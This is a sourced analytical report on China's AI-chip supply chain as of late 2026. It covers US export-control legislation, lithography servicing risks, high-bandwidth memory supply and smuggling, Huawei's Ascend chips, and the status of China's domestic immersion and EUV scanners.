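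Under the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), the administration would first press allies to adopt matching controls. If an ally had not done so within 150 days, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on that country's equipment, requiring licences for sales and servicing, with a policy of refusing them. A single waiver could extend the deadline by up to 90 days. Factories in China that foreign companies already own would be exempt from the countrywide rules.

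The bill would also cover foreign goods with any American content, removing the 25% threshold that hindered Washington over EUV in 2018.

The bill's Senate text names SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC as companies that warrant comprehensive controls, so spreading production to Hua Hong would not avoid the restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that the restrictions would automatically cover the named companies' subsidiaries and affiliates, along with spare parts and technical support. Lawmakers have since dropped a nationwide ban on cryogenic etching tools from the bill, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers*. Existing rules already kept those tools from Chinese chipmakers.

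As of 8 December 2026 the MATCH Act was not law. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress aims to pass before the end of the year. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures for the defence bill on 3 December. But IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considers the act too broad and thinks it may slip to 2027. If it became law on the last day of 2026, allies would have until the end of May 2027, or late August with the waiver. Chinese firms could use those months to buy more machines and parts.

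The Dutch foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" (People's Daily Online, 2026, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*), and the trade minister planned talks in Washington that week. Japan faces the same deadline, and its toolmakers Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon would also lose business, but its government appears to have made no comparable public objection.

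ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the law would backfire by speeding up China's development of competing machines, according to Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*. ASML has a lot to lose from the law. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of its sales are at risk, close to its total annual sales in China. JPMorgan estimates a smaller loss, 10% of ASML's 2028 revenue, as relayed by 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. Dassen may still be right that a ban would give China more incentive to replace ASML, but that incentive is already strong, and a ban would add only so much to it.

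### How fast output would fall without servicing

ChinaTalk reports that some experts think all of China's advanced tools would be inoperable within a year. ChinaTalk doubts that the factories would stop so suddenly, because local engineers and substitute parts would keep some machines working.

The United States restricted American toolmakers' support for China's advanced factories in October 2022, but SMIC still brought N+2 and N+3 to market. A lithography ban would probably do more damage, because Chinese firms had local or Japanese substitutes for much of the American equipment but have no good substitute for ASML's scanners.

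Nobody has published a failure rate for scanners running without their maker's support. If a third of the working machines failed each year, SMIC's advanced lines, starting with 28 scanners and 60,000 wafers a month, would fall to about 40,000 wafers a month after one year and 27,000 after two. At that failure rate, SMIC could still make 20,000 wafers a month of Ascend AI chips for nearly three years if it gave up phone chips, because the Ascend wafers need only about nine scanners.

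The state could extend this by taking parts or whole machines from factories that make older chips. At the same failure rate, a fleet of 180 would still have about 36 working scanners after four years, in theory enough for SMIC's current advanced output. But moving scanners between factories is slow, and relocated machines need careful recalibration, which ASML's engineers do. China would also lose much of its memory and older chip production.

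Yield could fall before the scanners stop working, because badly calibrated scanners misalign patterns. If the defect density rose from 0.26 to 0.4 per square centimetre, the yield of a 400 mm² Ascend die would fall from 35% to 20%. SMIC would then lose more than 40% of its good AI dies even if every scanner kept running.

A collapse within a few months therefore looks unlikely, especially if the factories have stockpiled parts. A large fall over one to three years is more plausible, with production of older chips and phone chips cut first. The fall would be slower if Washington enforced the law weakly, as ChinaTalk expects. Much also depends on whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could still supply lasers. ChinaTalk thinks this is unclear, although the Senate text appears broad enough to stop both.

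## High-bandwidth memory: the other scarce part

SMIC has enough scanners to print far more AI dies than Huawei sells, but those dies need memory fast enough to keep up with them. The best kind, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), is much scarcer in China than logic wafers. Until 2026, Huawei got most of its HBM from South Korea, largely by rushing to buy it just before the American export rule of December 2024.

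### What HBM does and how factories make it

For each word it writes, a chip running a language model has to read much of the model from memory. If the memory is slow, the arithmetic units sit idle. HBM is fast because it has many connections. A stack of HBM3E, the generation that brings in most HBM revenue, has 1,024 data lines that each carry at least 9.2 billion bits a second, for a total of about 1.2 terabytes a second.

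A stack starts as ordinary memory (DRAM) wafers. The factory etches thousands of holes into the silicon and fills them with copper so signals can pass vertically through each die. It then glues each wafer to a carrier, grinds it down to about 50 micrometres, cuts it into dies, and bonds eight or more dies into a stack with tiny solder bumps.

Every layer adds a chance of failure. If each of eight bonding steps succeeds 98% of the time, 85% of stacks work, but at 95% per step only 66% do. A bad bond near the top also wastes the good dies underneath.

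Lack of EUV matters less for HBM than for logic. Memory cells form a dense, regular grid, which suits self-aligned patterning, and the American firm Micron built its HBM3E from dies printed without EUV. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, can also do without EUV by using more exposures per wafer. If each wafer needs 20 immersion exposures, as guessed earlier, 100,000 HBM wafers a month would occupy about 15 scanners.

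The controls on the other tools have gaps, as the appendix to Epoch AI's analysis and an earlier article by Patel and colleagues show:

| Step | Main foreign toolmakers | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching the holes | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam's tools only |
| Filling them with copper | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Thinning the wafer | DISCO, Accretech | Limited restrictions |
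| Gluing it to a carrier | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group | No |
| Cutting out the dies | DISCO and others | No |
| Bonding the stack | Hanmi | Newer machines only |

Patel and colleagues think the restrictions on bonding machines do little harm, because older machines can do the work more slowly at little extra cost. CXMT also stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, and the Chinese packaging firms JCET and Tongfu are building their own capacity to drill and stack.

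### The 2024 stockpile

Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to China in December 2024, between the announcement of the US controls and the compliance deadline. They put Samsung's total shipments to China at 11.4 million stacks, and other suppliers bring the total to about 13 million. The press had discussed the rule for months before the announcement, so buyers had plenty of warning.

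Most of these stacks are an older generation, HBM2E, and hold 16 GB each. An Ascend 910C needs eight of them, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips before assembly losses.

Epoch AI's assumptions give a rough estimate of how many stacks Huawei has left. It supposes that 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. In late 2024 and 2025 Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. If a fifth of packages failed and their memory was lost, that production used 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would make about 280,000 more 910Cs at the same failure rate, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up these stacks during 2026.

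The number of stacks left depends heavily on the 80% share, which is a guess. At the start of 2026, Huawei had enough left to make 540,000 910Cs if it had received all 13 million stacks, but almost none if it had received 60%. Either way, the stockpile gave Huawei about two years.

### Smuggled memory

The rules ban exports of HBM on its own, but whether a finished package can be exported depends on its processor. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises an investigation by the news outlet The Information into how smugglers exploit this. One smuggler runs a design firm that makes processors too weak for data centres. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to these processors, and the packages go to Hong Kong under the processor's export code. Couriers carry them into mainland China, where workshops heat them to soften the solder, then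 remove the memory. Many stacks crack or warp in the process.

A Shenzhen broker said one unit of HBM3E now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit means a stack, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost about $16,000, more than 40% of the card's September price.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much HBM is smuggled. The Information's sources are anonymous, and its account contains no shipment totals, seizures or failure rates. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the rules. Epoch AI has made an estimate, which it calls highly speculative, from the published monthly revenues of CoAsia and Faraday, two distributors that analysts accuse of selling restricted HBM to China. Epoch treats revenue above their usual level as smuggling, converts it to memory at $15 per GB, and assumes 80% goes to Huawei. That would be enough memory for about 150,000 910Cs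 in 2025 and 80,000 950DTs in 2026.

That method could overestimate or underestimate the amount of smuggled memory. Revenue can rise for legitimate reasons, and at $30 per GB the same money would buy half as much memory. But these two companies' accounts would not show memory smuggled by others. Patel and colleagues, who exposed the alleged scheme, wrote in September 2025 that both firms' revenues had returned to normal and that the trade had probably stopped. If the 2026 estimate is right, the trade resumed.

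Huawei reportedly told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, would mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and asked some of them to find it themselves. If the report is right, this is the best sign that smuggling matters.

### CXMT's ramp

SemiAnalysis estimates how many wafers CXMT starts each month for HBM, and Epoch AI reads the estimates as year-end rates: 5,000 in 2025, 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. CXMT would reach these rates mostly by converting lines that already make ordinary memory. HBM takes about 9% of CXMT's wafers in 2026.

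Finished chips lag well behind these numbers. Epoch AI assumes five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing an AI chip, so chips completed in 2026 use wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026. If production ramps up steadily, CXMT will have started at most about 110,000 wafers in that period, less than a third of a full year's output at 30,000 a month.

Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports that only 20–30% of CXMT's HBM3E meets specifications, against about 70% at SK Hynix, the market leader. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. The report's two unnamed sources say CXMT is going ahead with production because Chinese chip designers cannot get enough memory elsewhere.

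HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), a short item on a Hungarian hardware site, appears to give yields of 30% for the memory dies and 70% for stacking. Together these give an overall yield of 21%, which fits the Reuters range, but the site does not explain where the two figures come from. If they are right, CXMT's main problem is making fast enough dies, and better bonding machines would not solve it. A 70% yield over eight layers already means that about 96% of the bonding steps succeed.

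If an HBM die measures about 110 mm² and holds 3 GB, about 580 dies fit on a wafer. At a 25% yield, a wafer gives about 435 GB, or 18 stacks of 24 GB, so the 110,000 wafers would make about 2 million stacks. Patel and colleagues forecast the same number for 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. The agreement is weak support for the estimate because both calculations depend on SemiAnalysis's view of CXMT's capacity.

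Two million stacks now looks high for 2026. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT began making HBM3E only in the summer, in small quantities. In late October the company expected only limited production by the end of the year, and Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* reports that mass production may begin in 2027. CXMT could have started 30,000 HBM wafers a month by December only if it were also making a lot of older HBM or accepting a lot of waste.

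There are reasons to expect Chinese HBM production to improve. CXMT has sent customers a second version of its HBM3E with changes meant to raise yields, and in September it announced mass production on its fifth-generation DRAM process, according to TechNode's *CXMT announces mass production of fifth-generation DRAM platform* (2026). A smaller Chinese company, XMC, also makes HBM, though Epoch AI assumes its output is only a tenth of CXMT's. Huawei plans to present its own HBM design at a chip conference in February 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026), but it would still need a factory to make it.

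### Two memories for one processor

Huawei designed the Ascend 950 around this shortage. Its two versions, the 950PR and the 950DT, use the same compute dies with different memory. The 950PR uses HiBL 1.0 and the 950DT uses HiZQ 2.0, both of which Huawei describes as its own HBM designs.

| | 910C | 950PR | 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 128 GB | 128 GB | 144 GB |
| Memory speed | About 3.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
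| Time to read the whole memory once | 40 ms | 80 ms | 36 ms |

Epoch AI doubts that the 950PR's memory is HBM in the usual sense. In a purported photograph of the package, the memory modules sit too far from the compute dies for HBM, and the memory's low speed is closer to that of LPDDR, the cheaper memory used in phones and laptops. In early 2026, CXMT was making enough LPDDR for hundreds of thousands of chips but very little HBM. Huawei has not said who makes the memory or how, so it could also be a custom hybrid from CXMT.

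The slower memory hurts decode, when the chip writes its answer, much more than prefill, when it processes the user's request. During prefill, the chip processes the whole request at once and uses each piece of the model for many words, so it does a lot of arithmetic for every byte it reads. During decode, it writes one word at a time and reads the model again for each word.

If a model fills a chip's memory and the chip must read all of it for every word, a 950PR can write at most 12 words a second for each user, and a 950DT about 28. Real systems do better, because many models use only part of their weights for each word, and a chip can serve several users with one read. But the 950PR is still at a disadvantage in decode, and Reuters reports that the 950DT is built mainly for decode and for developing models. In 2025, Patel and colleagues called LPDDR unsuitable for leading language models,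 because modern training has a model generate large amounts of text.

The cheaper memory nevertheless lets Huawei sell many more chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends:

- 750,000 950PRs with the slower memory
- 430,000 910Cs with HBM from the stockpile, which smuggled HBM helped to stretch in 2025
- 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM

Only 16% of the chips would use Chinese HBM. Patel and colleagues had predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Their prediction may prove right for chips with HBM, but the 950PR makes up the difference. Huawei's announced plans through 2029 include no other chip of this kind.

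### When logic would become the limit again

Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to stop limiting Ascend production by the end of 2025, and thought Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM. If that estimate assumes their figure of 20,000 wafers a month, SMIC would need about 21 finished chips from each wafer, more than half of the 40 possible if every die worked. Reported 910C yields of 20–40% suggest fewer. But even 2 million 910Cs would need far more HBM than is available, so HBM would still limit production if yields were much lower.

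A logic wafer makes about 25 Ascend 950s, which need 2,400 GB of HBM in the smaller, 96 GB version of the 950DT. The 960DT has 288 GB, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), and probably needs twice the silicon, so a wafer would make half as many chips and need about 3,600 GB. The table shows how many logic wafers' worth of chips CXMT's HBM could supply each month.

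| Year-end | HBM wafer starts | 950DT, 25% HBM yield | 960DT, 25% HBM yield | 960DT, 70% HBM yield | SMIC's advanced capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30,000 | 5,400 | 3,600 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 10,000 | 6,600 | 19,000 | 80,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 18,000 | 12,000 | 34,000 | No estimate |

In 2026, CXMT can supply enough memory for less than a tenth of SMIC's advanced wafers. Even if CXMT matched SK Hynix's yield in 2028, it would make only enough HBM for 34,000 logic wafers a month. Fifty million phone chips a year would use another 13,000 wafers a month, and 750,000 950PR chips would use about 3,000. The total of 50,000 wafers a month is still below SMIC's projected capacity for 2027.

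Logic could become the limit by 2028 in several ways, most of which also require CXMT's yields to improve:

- **Poor logic yields.** If SMIC's defect density is 0.5 per square centimetre instead of 0.26, the 34,000 wafers become about 88,000.
- **More computing per gigabyte.** Epoch AI notes that Huawei could pair less memory with each unit of compute, as Nvidia does. Doubling the logic for each gigabyte would take 68,000 wafers, and phone chips would push the total past 80,000.
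- **Large-scale smuggling.** Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, worth over $40 billion. It calls this implausible. Making that many chips would also take about 90,000 logic wafers a month, more than SMIC is expected to have.
- **Loss of servicing.** If ASML's engineers left, SMIC's output of advanced wafers could fall by more than half in two years.

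CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026), a paper from a Central European think tank, argues that China can make neither logic nor memory at the quality and volume it needs. Memory could still be the immediate limit on the number of chips. SMIC's process restricts how much computing each chip can do, and extra HBM would not change that. But until CXMT's output grows several times over, a few more immersion scanners at SMIC would add hardly any AI chips with HBM.

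## China's home-built scanners: what exists at the end of 2026

SMIC prints its AI dies on scanners that ASML built and still maintains. If the Netherlands stops ASML from selling or servicing them, China will need its own. Chinese firms already sell scanners for older chips. They also have a few immersion machines in testing and one EUV prototype. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the prototype produced light but had not yet made working chips.

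Chinese makers have published the most about their least advanced machines. Almost everything outsiders know about the immersion scanner and the EUV prototype comes from anonymous sources.

| Machine | What its makers have shown | What unnamed sources report | What is only planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMEE's dry scanners | Cutaway models at a trade fair; the real machines are on sale | – | – |
| Aishengna's immersion scanner | Nothing | SMIC has tested a version since September 2025; about five machines due in 2026 | About 20 machines in 2027 |
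| Shenzhen EUV prototype | Nothing | It makes EUV light but no working chips | Working chips by 2028 |
| Langdao's EUV light source | A prototype at a trade fair; the company advertises more than 15 watts | – | Mass production in three to five years |

### SMEE's dry scanners

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002, makes dry scanners, which send light to the wafer through air instead of water. The best scanner it ships, the SSA600, is a 90 nm-class machine, according to Tom's Hardware. In November 2026, SMEE displayed models of two others at an import fair in Shanghai. They use 248 nm and 365 nm light, which suits older chips and the coarser layers of newer ones.

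SMEE claims that Chinese suppliers make more than 90% of the key parts, that the machines are available over 92% of the time, and that customers have run more than 10 million wafers through them. The business newspaper 21世纪经济报道 reported these claims in *重大突破！我国新一代光刻机模型亮相* (2026). If the wafer total counts every pass through a machine, a single imported immersion scanner would match it in about six and a half years at the 130,000 passes a month assumed earlier.

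SMEE says its imaging equals that of comparable foreign machines, while its overlay and speed are still catching up. In December 2025, SMEE won a government contract worth about $16 million for a scanner with a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay of 15 nm. ASML's immersion scanners have an overlay of about 2 nm.

SMEE also announced an immersion scanner for 28 nm chips in 2023, but no factory has put it to use. State media reported that SMEE had successfully developed it, then deleted the report. Chinese suppliers won only 18% of the country's lithography equipment purchases in 2025, compared with more than 40% in etching and thin-film deposition.

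### The immersion scanner

SMIC is testing a machine from a different company, Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai startup founded in 2022. Yuliangsheng is an affiliate of SiCarrier, an equipment maker backed by Huawei. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC had begun trials of the immersion scanner, codenamed Mount Everest, and hoped to use it on production lines from 2027. The newspaper compared it to ASML's NXT:1950i, which went on sale in 2008. By late 2025 Yuliangsheng had reportedly delivered three machines for testing.

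On 27 July 2026 The Information reported that an unidentified state-backed company had started making immersion scanners, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. Reuters then named the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, citing one person, in a report carried by The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The source said that Aishengna absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, and that its machine needs more testing and is far from matching ASML's.

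Public records show that Aishengna was set up in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) from two state-owned shareholders, and that it shares an address with Yuliangsheng. They don't confirm the reports about its machines, and the company has no website and has announced nothing.

Sources disagree on whether the five machines have left the factory. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026), dated 30 July, reports that Aishengna was already delivering them. A day earlier, Reuters expected deliveries to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT later in the year. In November, the finance site 中财网's *国产DUV光刻机量产突破 28nm设备加速替代* (2026) still presented July's numbers as a forecast. These first machines are for validation, the trial period in which a factory checks whether a tool is good enough for production.

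Five machines are about 4% of the roughly 130 immersion scanners that ASML ships in a typical year. JP Morgan's analysts cautioned that a handful of tools falls far short of high-volume manufacturing, which depends on yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafers. ASML's fastest immersion scanners print 330 wafers an hour, but nobody has published the Chinese machine's throughput or any of the other three figures.

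Many critical parts still come from Japan, and Tom's Hardware attributes the 2026 output of only about five scanners to supplier delays. The target of 20 depends on a domestic parts industry that does not exist yet, and Japan could restrict exports of those parts, as it did with scanners. Materials are also a weak point, with Chinese suppliers' share of immersion photoresist below 1%, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026).

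Aishengna will find buyers even if its machines are poor, because since the end of 2025 Chinese factories adding capacity have had to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic makers.

Speed alone would not rule the machines out for AI chips, and alignment is the harder problem. If they run at half the pace assumed earlier for imported scanners and each wafer needs 60 exposures, five of them would finish about 5,400 wafers a month. Huawei's 2026 target for the Ascend 950PR requires about 3,100 a month.

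### Why 7 nm chips need better alignment

The Chinese scanner reportedly prints 28 nm-class features in one exposure and can reach 7 nm, in theory even 5 nm, through multipatterning. An immersion scanner with optics like ASML's has enough resolution for this. But the scanner has to place each pattern much more accurately on a 7 nm chip than on a 28 nm one.

In a 28 nm-class chip the finest wires are roughly 80 nm apart and 40 nm wide, and one exposure prints the whole layer, so the pattern only has to line up with the layer beneath. If a vertical connection as wide as the wire lands 8 nm off-centre, it still covers 80% of the wire and stays 32 nm from the next one. In a 7 nm-class chip the wires are 40 nm apart and 20 nm wide. With the same 8 nm error, the connection covers 60% of the wire and is 12 nm from the next one.

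Cuts in self-aligned lines leave even less room for misalignment. If the lines are spaced 40 nm center to center, the best opening for a cut is 40 nm wide, which covers the 20 nm line and half the gap on each side. The opening can drift 10 nm before it either leaves part of the line intact or touches the next one. The margin is a quarter of the line spacing, or about 8 nm for the tightest wires in SMIC's N+3 process.

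Small variations in the width of the lines and openings use up some of that margin. Suppose 5 nm remains for misalignment. Scanner makers usually quote overlay as three standard deviations, the error that 99.7% of measured points stay within. With an overlay of 2.5 nm, the 5 nm limit is six standard deviations away and almost nothing misses. With an overlay of 5 nm, the limit is only three standard deviations away and about one place in 370 misses.

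The table shows the effect on whole dies. It assumes ten exposures this tight, with 20 separately aligned areas on a 400 mm² AI die and seven on a 140 mm² phone die.

| Overlay | Places that miss, per exposure | Phone dies with no miss | AI dies with no miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 nm | Almost none | 100% | 100% |
| 4 nm | 0.02% | 99% | 97% |
| 5 nm | 0.27% | 83% | 58% |
| 6 nm | 1.2% | 42% | 8% |

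The numbers of areas and exposures are illustrative, but other reasonable choices give a similarly steep drop in yield. A scanner with an overlay of 4 nm would be usable, while one with 6 nm would ruin nearly every AI die. At 15 nm, the figure in SMEE's government contract, about a third of all areas would be too far out of alignment on each exposure. Ordinary defects would add to these losses.

Getting from 6 nm to 4 nm is hard because many things can move a pattern by a few nanometres. Silicon expands by 2.6 parts per million per degree Celsius, so a wafer that is 0.01°C too warm is about 8 nm too wide. In an immersion scanner, evaporating water also cools the wafer unevenly.

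Printing a chip's layers on different scanners adds another alignment error, because each scanner's lens distorts the image in its own way. Tom's Hardware gives an overlay of 2.5 nm for ASML's current flagship, while heise online gives less than 1 nm. The larger figure is probably for layers printed on two different machines, and the smaller for layers printed on the same one. SMIC's lines are full of ASML scanners, so Aishengna's machines would have to match ASML's distortions as well as align with layers they printed themselves.

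SMIC could avoid much of this by using the new machines only for the easy layers. By ASML's 2016 count, 19 of the 54 exposures in a 7 nm chip would stay on immersion scanners even in a factory with EUV, so those 19 are probably among the less demanding. At 60,000 wafers a month, they would occupy about nine scanners of ASML's speed, roughly a third of what SMIC's advanced lines need. Moving this work to home-built machines would free the imported ones for the cuts. CXMT and Hua Hong could also use home-built machines for memory and older logic.

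### How an EUV machine works

A Chinese immersion scanner would be a late copy of a familiar kind of machine. An EUV scanner needs a different light source, optics and type of mask from an immersion scanner.

The light comes from droplets of tin that a laser turns into plasma. A curved collector mirror beside the plasma focuses the light through a small opening into the scanner. The plasma also throws off tin, which settles on the mirror and dulls it, so factories have to replace it regularly. More laser power produces more light but wears out the mirror faster.

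Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the scanner keeps the light's whole path in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The mask is also a mirror, with an absorbing material on it in the pattern of the circuit. Stages inside the vacuum move the mask and the wafer in opposite directions, synchronised to within about a nanometre. The optics shrink the image to a quarter of its size, so the mask has to move four times as fast as the wafer.

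Each mirror is made of alternating thin layers of molybdenum and silicon and reflects at most about 70% of the light. The light reflects about 11 times between the opening and the wafer, so about 2% of it (0.7^11) arrives. If 250 watts enter the scanner, about 5 watts reach the wafer. If each mirror reflected 65% instead, only 0.9% of the light would arrive, less than half as much.

A light source is therefore only part of the problem. The technology site 钛媒体's *厚度决定速度* cites Chinese brokers' estimates that the source accounts for 15–20% of an EUV scanner's value. It also reports that few firms can make the main parts. The German company Trumpf supplies the laser, and Zeiss, also German, makes all the mirrors. ASML bought Cymer, which builds the source, and has exclusive agreements with Trumpf and Zeiss.

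### The Shenzhen prototype

China has built one machine that combines an EUV source with optics, according to two people with knowledge of the project cited in Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). By their account, former ASML engineers finished the prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. It generates EUV light but had produced no working chips by December 2025. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

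A machine can print trial patterns on a wafer long before it can make working chips, which need dozens of layers to come out right. Tom's Hardware goes further than Reuters, reporting that the prototype has not exposed a wafer at all, which would put it at an earlier stage.

The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor, whereas ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. The engineers failed to match ASML's dimensions and made their machine many times larger to get more power. The optics are a more serious weakness than the size, which matters little in a test machine. The team has struggled to obtain mirrors like Zeiss's. A state institute in Changchun got the prototype working by feeding the light into its optical system, but the mirrors still need a lot of refinement.

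The project uses many second-hand parts, salvaging components from older ASML machines and buying others through intermediary companies that hide the real customer. It also uses export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon, according to two sources. Canon said it was unaware of such reports, and Nikon declined to comment. About 100 recent graduates take apart EUV and DUV components and reassemble them on camera, and those who succeed get bonuses. Salvage can supply one prototype, but producing scanners in volume requires factories that can make every part repeatedly.

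Reuters' account is detailed, and some of it came from more than two sources. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst formerly of ASML, told Reuters that the project was "no doubt" technically feasible and that the question was how long it would take. But no photograph, measurement or printed wafer has appeared.

### The 15-watt light source

Langdao Silex displayed an EUV source at a Shanghai industry fair in October 2026. The company was founded in 2024 and grew out of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Staff at the stand said that 90% of the source was Chinese-made, that it could be used for exposure tests, and that mass production was three to five years away, according to the Shanghai news service 上观新闻 in *上观：中国极紫外光源样机国产化率达90%，目前距离量产还需3—5年*. 钛媒体 calls it China's first source with all the main parts assembled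 and lit together. If Reuters is right about the Shenzhen prototype, it is only the first shown in public.

Langdao's product page lists a 1,000-watt laser, more than 15 watts of EUV light and over 100 hours of continuous operation, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026). EconoTimes could not confirm that this was the model on display. It also notes that Langdao does not state where it measured the 15 watts, which matters because much of the light does not get past the collector.

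HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) reports that the source converts more than 2% of the laser's energy into EUV light, without an exact figure. At exactly 2%, a 1,000-watt laser would produce 20 watts of EUV light, and a collector that reflects at most 70% could deliver no more than 14 watts. Either the conversion rate is well above 2%, or the 15-watt figure describes light near the plasma and the scanner would receive much less.

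ASML says a 250-watt source let its machines print 125 wafers an hour in 2018. It had a 500-watt prototype by 2022 and demonstrated 1,000 watts in 2025. At the 2018 ratio of wafers to watts, a scanner with ASML's optics and a 15-watt source would print about eight wafers an hour, or somewhat more, because loading and moving a wafer takes the same time at any power.

Eight wafers an hour is far too slow for a commercial factory, but a determined state could tolerate it. A 7 nm chip with nine EUV layers would need nine passes per wafer, so one such scanner running nonstop would finish about 600 wafers a month. Five or six of them could process the wafers needed for Huawei's 2026 950PR target. But China has no scanner to put the source in, and 100 hours of operation is only about four days.

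The source may first be used for inspection, which uses EUV light to look for flaws in masks and wafers and needs far less power than printing. In August, the news site 快科技's *ASML的第二道防线被撕开缺口！国产量检测要用EUV了* (2026) listed Langdao among five Chinese firms entering EUV inspection. Langdao is also developing a more powerful source, the FlintMicro, which it says is past the proof-of-concept stage.

South Korean specialists doubt that the display means much. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo 2026), Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suggests that China may be publicising prototypes to persuade Washington that the controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University adds that state-funded projects need visible results to attract more money. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* similarly argues that local governments win attention in Beijing by announcing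 breakthroughs.

Sceptics can cite precedents such as the rumour TrendForce relayed in March 2025 that trial production with a Chinese EUV machine would start that year and mass production in 2026. No primary source ever confirmed it. But Aishengna and the Shenzhen laboratory have announced nothing, so the urge to impress cannot explain the reports about them. Those reports rely on a few anonymous people, who may be mistaken or have their own reasons to talk.

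### Rival ways of making the light

Several other Chinese teams are working on EUV sources, but none has shown one strong enough for production. Lin Nan, a former ASML light-source scientist, leads a group that uses a solid-state laser instead of ASML's carbon dioxide laser. It converts 3.42% of the laser's energy into EUV light, while a commercial source needs about 5.5%. A team at the Harbin Institute of Technology vaporises tin between two electrodes and turns it into plasma with an electric discharge. Tom's Hardware puts its output at about 100 watts, a sixth of that of ASML's production sources, while TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* describes the technology as 15 years old and a twentieth as powerful as the West's. TrendForce repeated reports that Huawei was testing such a system in Dongguan, but those reports are based on images that tipsters posted online. According to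 the IBS Electronics vendor blog post *china shrinks euv hefei lumiverse unveils desktop light source for 14nm chips*, Hefei Lumiverse fires a laser into gas to make a steady beam of about a microwatt. That is enough only for inspection and laboratory work. Tsinghua University has proposed a particle accelerator 100 to 150 metres in circumference but has not built it.

In a news report copied to SemiWiki, Lumiverse's spokesman said that China could not make the collector mirrors that ASML's method needs. But in November 2026, 钛媒体 listed them among the parts that Chinese institutes can now supply. Lumiverse sells a light source that doesn't need these mirrors, and 钛媒体 was celebrating Chinese industry, so neither is neutral.

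In 2025 the city of Hangzhou announced Xizhi, a machine that uses an electron beam instead of EUV light to draw circuits directly onto the wafer, without a mask. Officials claimed it can draw lines 8 nm wide, finer than a standard EUV scanner can print in one exposure. The beam draws the pattern point by point, while a scanner projects a whole field at once, so CSIS expects Xizhi to be useful for research and making masks but too slow to mass-produce AI chips.

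## ASML's history as a yardstick: forecasts of when China will have its own machines

At the end of 2026, China's immersion scanners are in factory trials, and its EUV prototype has yet to make a working chip. ASML is the only company that has taken both kinds of machine from these stages to mass production of advanced chips, so most forecasts of China's progress start from ASML's history.

### How long ASML took

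The industry took 30 years to get from the first DUV research scanner to 7 nm chips. In the AI Futures Project's chronology, Nikon delivered that scanner in 1988 and ASML sold its first DUV machine in 1991, both using 248 nm light. ASML moved to 193 nm light in 1998 and shipped its first immersion scanner in 2004. The NXT:1980Di followed in 2015, and TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018.

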